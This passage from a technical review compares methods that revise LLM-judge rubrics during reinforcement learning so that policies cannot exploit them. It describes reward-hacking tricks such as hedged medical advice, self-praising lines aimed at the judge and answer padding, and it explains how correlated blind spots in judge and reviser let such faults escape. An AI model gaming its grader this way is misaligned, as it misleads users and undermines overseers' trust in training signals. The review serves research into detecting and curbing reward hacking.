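At each training step in Rezaei and colleagues' method, the current policy and a control answer the same prompt. The control is either the untrained policy or the policy from one step earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini reads eight pairs of answers, with one from each source, and lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover. It is instructed to watch for answers that satisfy the rubric's wording but not its intent. It turns the differences into weighted criteria, and a second call merges duplicates, which adds about eight new criteria to the human-written ones.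 GPT-4.1-mini then grades the answers against the longer rubric, and GRPO updates the policy.

Suppose the chest-pain policy has learned to write answers like D, which scores 11/12 because of the line "if it gets worse, consider emergency help", while A scores 9/12. A reviser that compares the two could add a criterion with weight 5 requiring that the advice to call an ambulance not depend on the symptoms getting worse. If the judge applies this criterion correctly, A scores 14/17 (0.82) and D scores 11/17 (0.65). The judge still makes its original mistake, but the new criterion outweighs it.

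The choice of control matters because the reviser looks for differences between the control's answers and the current policy's. Once a trick has spread, the current policy and its immediate predecessor both use it, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal it, but a comparison with the untrained policy's answers still would. In the experiments, the two controls worked about equally well, perhaps because no trick had spread that far.

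Revision also has to add a criterion that penalizes an exploit while some answers still don't use it, because a criterion that every answer in a group fails has no effect under GRPO.

Methods also differ in how long a new criterion lasts. Rezaei and colleagues' algorithm discards the added criteria and writes new ones at every step. Shao and colleagues keep a permanent set, which a model writes from search results before training, and a limited pool of later additions. After each step they delete any addition that gave every answer the same score, then keep those whose scores varied most. A criterion that penalizes a trick is therefore deleted once no answer uses the trick. The trick could then return and go unpenalized until the criteria writer detects it again.

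*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes only small changes to the rubric. A criterion can be replaced only when all eight answers to a prompt earn full marks on it. GPT-5.4 then replaces at most three such criteria with new ones that have the same maximum scores, and the judge rescores the same eight answers before the policy update. If the replaced criteria carry 30% of the weight, no answer's reward can change by more than 0.3.

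In one example, all eight scripts for a ghost story earned full marks for including the elements the user had requested. The replacement criterion tested whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script still earned full marks, while another, which revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained, scored zero.

### What tells the reviser which answer is better

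A useful criterion has to favour the better answers, and human judgment or outside evidence could help determine which answers are better. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, people write the starting rubrics and o3-mini decides everything after that. One printed example shows several new criteria about protecting human neurons for a chemistry question about glyoxal. This may be an error in the figure, but the method has no step that would remove such criteria, since the second model call only merges duplicates.

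*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* uses prompts with seven ranked answers each to train the model that writes the criteria to favor better answers. That model sees only the current policy's answers, but it earns more reward when a judge using its criteria scores the ranked answers in the right order. Without this ranking reward, its average accuracy on six preference benchmarks fell only from 58.1% to 56.9%. Without the reward for separating the current policy's answers, it fell to 52.7%. Apparently, a language model's criteria favor better answers most of the time even without the ranking reward. But the benchmarks don't include answers from a policy that has learned to exploit the criteria, which is when the ranking reward should matter most.

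*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels. One Qwen3-8B model alternates between 50 training steps as the policy and 50 as the rubric writer, while a frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters scores the answers. The rubric writer earns reward for criteria that widen the gap between the judge's scores for a better and a worse answer. The main method of making these pairs treats the answer from later in training as the better one, on the assumption that the policy has improved.

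The assumption that newer answers are better fails when reward hacking begins. If recent answers contain a trick that older ones don't, the rubric writer earns reward for criteria that favour the trick. The rubric would then reward "Consider emergency help" because the policy had started writing it.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* has a similar weakness. When the rubric barely distinguishes a set of varied answers, the method stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones and trains the writer to widen the gap between their scores while keeping their order. This preserves any errors the old rubric made in ranking them. If all the scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the "better" answer, so the choice is arbitrary.

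Moya and colleagues proved that a checker's verdicts alone can't guarantee a repair, and this is relevant to both designs. The only other information the designs have about quality is what the language model learned before this training began.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers with known preferences as outside evidence. It trains the rubric writer and the judge in turns to recover those preferences, and is one of the few methods that corrects the judge as well as the criteria. Average accuracy across reward-model benchmarks was 74.8%, compared with 70.1% for an earlier model that had learned both jobs by imitation. But both parts stay fixed once policy training starts, so they can't respond to an exploit that appears later.

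### Gains over fixed rubrics

All four studies in the table report that revising the rubric led to better policies. The scores are percentages or points out of 100, but the tests differ, so scores should only be compared within a row.

| Study and test | Untrained | Fixed rubric | Revised rubric | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rezaei and colleagues, everyday questions | 39.0 | 62.2 | 68.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
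| DynamicRubric, AlpacaEval | 38.5 | 58.5 | 67.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Li and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | – | 67.5 | 69.3 | Mostly answer keys |
| Tian and colleagues, video scripts | 63.7 | 72.0 | 75.8 | GPT-5.4 |

Answer length accounts for part of the gain from revising the rubric in Rezaei and colleagues' experiments. On AlpacaEval, revision raised the win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. With a statistical correction for answer length, it raised the win rate from 28.0% to 30.4%, compared with 28.2% for the untrained model. Accuracy also improved slightly on questions with answer keys, which a revised rubric cannot influence, rising from 36.2% to 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond and from 79.9% to 80.5% on grade-school mathematics.

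Most of the tests in Li and colleagues' comparison also have answer keys. The policy trained with evolving rubrics beat one trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics by an average of 2.6 points, but nearly all of that lead came from one coding benchmark, where it scored 86.2% against 58.7%. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks to 0.3 points. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test of the twelve, the policy trained with evolving rubrics scored lower, at 42.2% against 45.5%. The evolving rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics on which of two HealthBench answers was better only 58.4% of the time, though GPT-4.1's rubrics did so only 52.5% of the time.

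Revision doesn't always help. Tian and colleagues adapted Shao and colleagues' method to script writing, and the resulting policy scored 70.4, below the 72.0 from a fixed rubric for each prompt. Another adapted method, which revises a rubric shared by all prompts, scored 71.6, compared with 72.8 for its fixed counterpart. Both adaptations may have been at a disadvantage because a rival team built them. Still, the results suggest that replacing criteria carelessly can remove useful feedback.

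Replacement criteria that deducted marks for a flaw the reviser had observed also led to a higher score (75.8) than those that rewarded a desirable quality (74.0). This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that the rubrics they studied put very little weight on errors.

GPT-5.4 both revised the rubrics and scored the scripts in this study, so the policy could have learned to fit that model's scoring biases. Tian and colleagues therefore had five computer science doctoral students compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each script. The majority preferred the revised-rubric script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric script in 13, with no winner in the other nine. This is the best evidence in these studies that people can see a gain from revising the rubrics, although none of the judges was a professional scriptwriter.

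### Two branches from one checkpoint

Tian and colleagues isolated the effect of a particular rubric revision, which comparing two full training runs can't do. They saved the policy just before the first revision of a rubric shared across prompts, then trained one branch from that checkpoint on the old rubric and another on the revised rubric for 20 steps. Both branches had the same data in the same order and the same random state, and neither rubric changed again.

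Averaged over three types of video, the revised branch led by 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 points after twenty, on a 100-point scale. Because the branches had identical starting points, this is good evidence that the revision caused the gain. But they began at steps 16 to 22, when the old rubric was still working, so the test shows that revision can speed up learning but not whether it can stop a decline. The test also covers only revisions of a shared rubric, while the study's larger gains came from revising each prompt's own rubric.

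DynamicRubric reports a related test in which, after one full round of training, the policy continued with either the existing criteria writer or one that had since trained on the policy's new answers. The updated writer produced larger gains on all four writing and conversation benchmarks. Training the writer further on the original policy's answers sometimes made it worse. Training the writer on current answers therefore seems to help, though here too the policy still improved with the outdated writer.

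### Repairs before training and rules against known tricks

Developers can also repair a rubric before training and then leave it unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested whether rubrics from their attack-and-repair loop train better policies. They generated rubrics for 2,000 user queries and trained three small models with GRPO. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

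For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with unrepaired rubrics and 33.6% with repaired ones. Rubrics refined by the method in *Chasing the Tail* gave a slightly higher ordinary win rate than the repaired ones (40.0% against 39.6%), but only 31.9% after length correction. Yang and colleagues describe this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since models often pad their answers to raise the reward. They also warn that errors by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric.

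A simpler defence is to add the same safeguards to every rubric. Rezaei and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which policies learned to mislead the judge by praising their own answers, with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". A criterion against self-praise can block that trick once someone knows about it.

Rezaei and colleagues added a fixed set of general requirements, taken from Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist study, to the human-written rubrics. The ordinary AlpacaEval win rate fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but the length-corrected rate rose from 28.0% to 30.3%. Revising the rubric during training gave length-corrected rates of 30.4% with the previous policy as the control and 31.5% with the untrained policy. Revision did clearly better on most other measures, but a few fixed rules seem to provide much of its restraint on padding while using far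 fewer resources.

### Revised rubrics in released models

Shao and colleagues used evolving rubrics to train DR Tulu-8B, a research agent whose weights, data and code are public. The model first learned from 16,000 examples of GPT-5 doing research, then trained on about 9,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses. The training used separate rewards for formatting, searching and citations, in addition to the criteria against observed tricks.

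Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research system. People wrote or checked the rubrics for all four benchmarks, so the test criteria were outside the revision process. The comparison shows that the training recipe as a whole worked, but it doesn't separate the effect of revising the rubrics from the effects of the other rewards or further training.

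A model trained with DynamicRubric answers all queries in the AI section of WeChat Search, which handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live test against the previous production model, it increased the number of searches, the time users spent and their positive actions, by amounts that Tencent keeps confidential. The rubric revision process had no control over these outcomes, but they are an uncertain measure of quality because people may search more whether or not an answer satisfies them. The test also didn't compare the model with a version of itself trained on fixed rubrics. Tencent can refresh the ranked answers over time, so the rubrics can continue to be guided by information from outside the policy.

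### Scores from a moving standard

Revising the rubric changes the reward scale, so rewards from different steps are no longer comparable. In Tian and colleagues' runs, every script had full marks on the criteria due for replacement, but the same scripts averaged 82% on the new criteria. If the replaced criteria carried 30% of the weight, replacing them would lower the reward by about 0.05 even though the scripts had not changed.

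Scoring the same answers under both versions lets us subtract such jumps and add up the remaining gains, but the total can still be misleading. Suppose one version of a rubric rewards completeness, the next rewards brevity, and revisions alternate between them. If the policy gains 0.1 under each version, the total after ten revisions is 1.0, the full range of a 0-to-1 scale, even though the answers have only alternated between long and short.

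Revising the rubric during training also makes hacking harder to measure. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate requires the same criteria at successive checkpoints. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping a fixed rubric only for monitoring, though this requires extra grading. All the studies here similarly test their policies on fixed benchmarks.

Revising the rubric could also make the policy stop meeting the retired criteria. Tian and colleagues scored new scripts at the end of training, and 90.4% still earned full marks on all the criteria that a revision had replaced. The policy therefore lost little of this behavior, but training continued for only one pass over the data after those replacements.

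### Faults that the reviser also misses

A reviser can only respond to a trick that it recognises as one. Suppose the judge overlooks 20% of faults and so does the reviser. If their errors are independent, both overlook a fault 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, close to the figure reported earlier for strong judges from different providers, the share is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.104

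The reviser would then miss about half of the faults that the judge misses. Revising the rubric stops the policy from exploiting the other half, and training shifts the policy toward the faults that both miss. A low initial rate of shared errors therefore gives little protection over a long training run.

The studies differ in how much they do about this. Shao and colleagues use GPT-4.1 models as both criteria writer and judge. In DynamicRubric, copies of one model can serve as the policy, the criteria writer and the judge. Tian and colleagues combine a reviser from OpenAI with a judge from Alibaba, which should help somewhat. Search results, as used in DR Tulu, can expose false statements, but they don't show whether a judge tends to accept vague ones.

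### Whether the runs lasted long enough

An experiment can show that revising the rubric stops exploitation only if training continues past the point where a fixed rubric fails. In every row of the table that includes a score for the untrained model, the fixed-rubric policy finished well above that score. Its quality may have peaked earlier and then slipped, but it didn't collapse, so those experiments can't show that revision prevents collapse.

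Tian and colleagues' script runs lasted 94 to 132 steps, whereas the fixed-rubric policies in *Rubric Dropout* peaked after 200 or more. Steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, but with runs this short there is no reason to think the policy had reached the stage where scores start to fall. In two further tests, of 200 and 308 steps, revised rubrics again did slightly better than fixed ones, but the fixed-rubric policies again scored above the untrained model. Each result comes from a single run.

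The longest test is in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, which ran Li and colleagues' alternating method for 1,000 steps. The average score on five benchmarks was 60.8 at step 500 and 61.0 at step 1,000. A policy that had degenerated into using templates would probably have scored lower, so this is some evidence against a general collapse. But the benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow checkable instructions, and a policy could keep those abilities while its open-ended answers became padded or misleading.

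The revisions also lost their effect on the training signal. The share of prompts whose answers all received the same reward was between 27% and 32% up to step 800, then rose to 44% by step 1,000. Quality may have levelled off because the policy was no longer learning much, which would postpone exploitation without making the rubric harder to exploit.

Tian and colleagues' two-branch design could show whether revising the rubric stops the exploitation if the branches started shortly before a fixed rubric's known peak and ran for several hundred steps beyond it. The answers would have to be scored by people or against an exact standard like the one in the arithmetic experiments, because a model that overlooks the same flaws as the reviser could miss the decline. None of these studies includes such a run.
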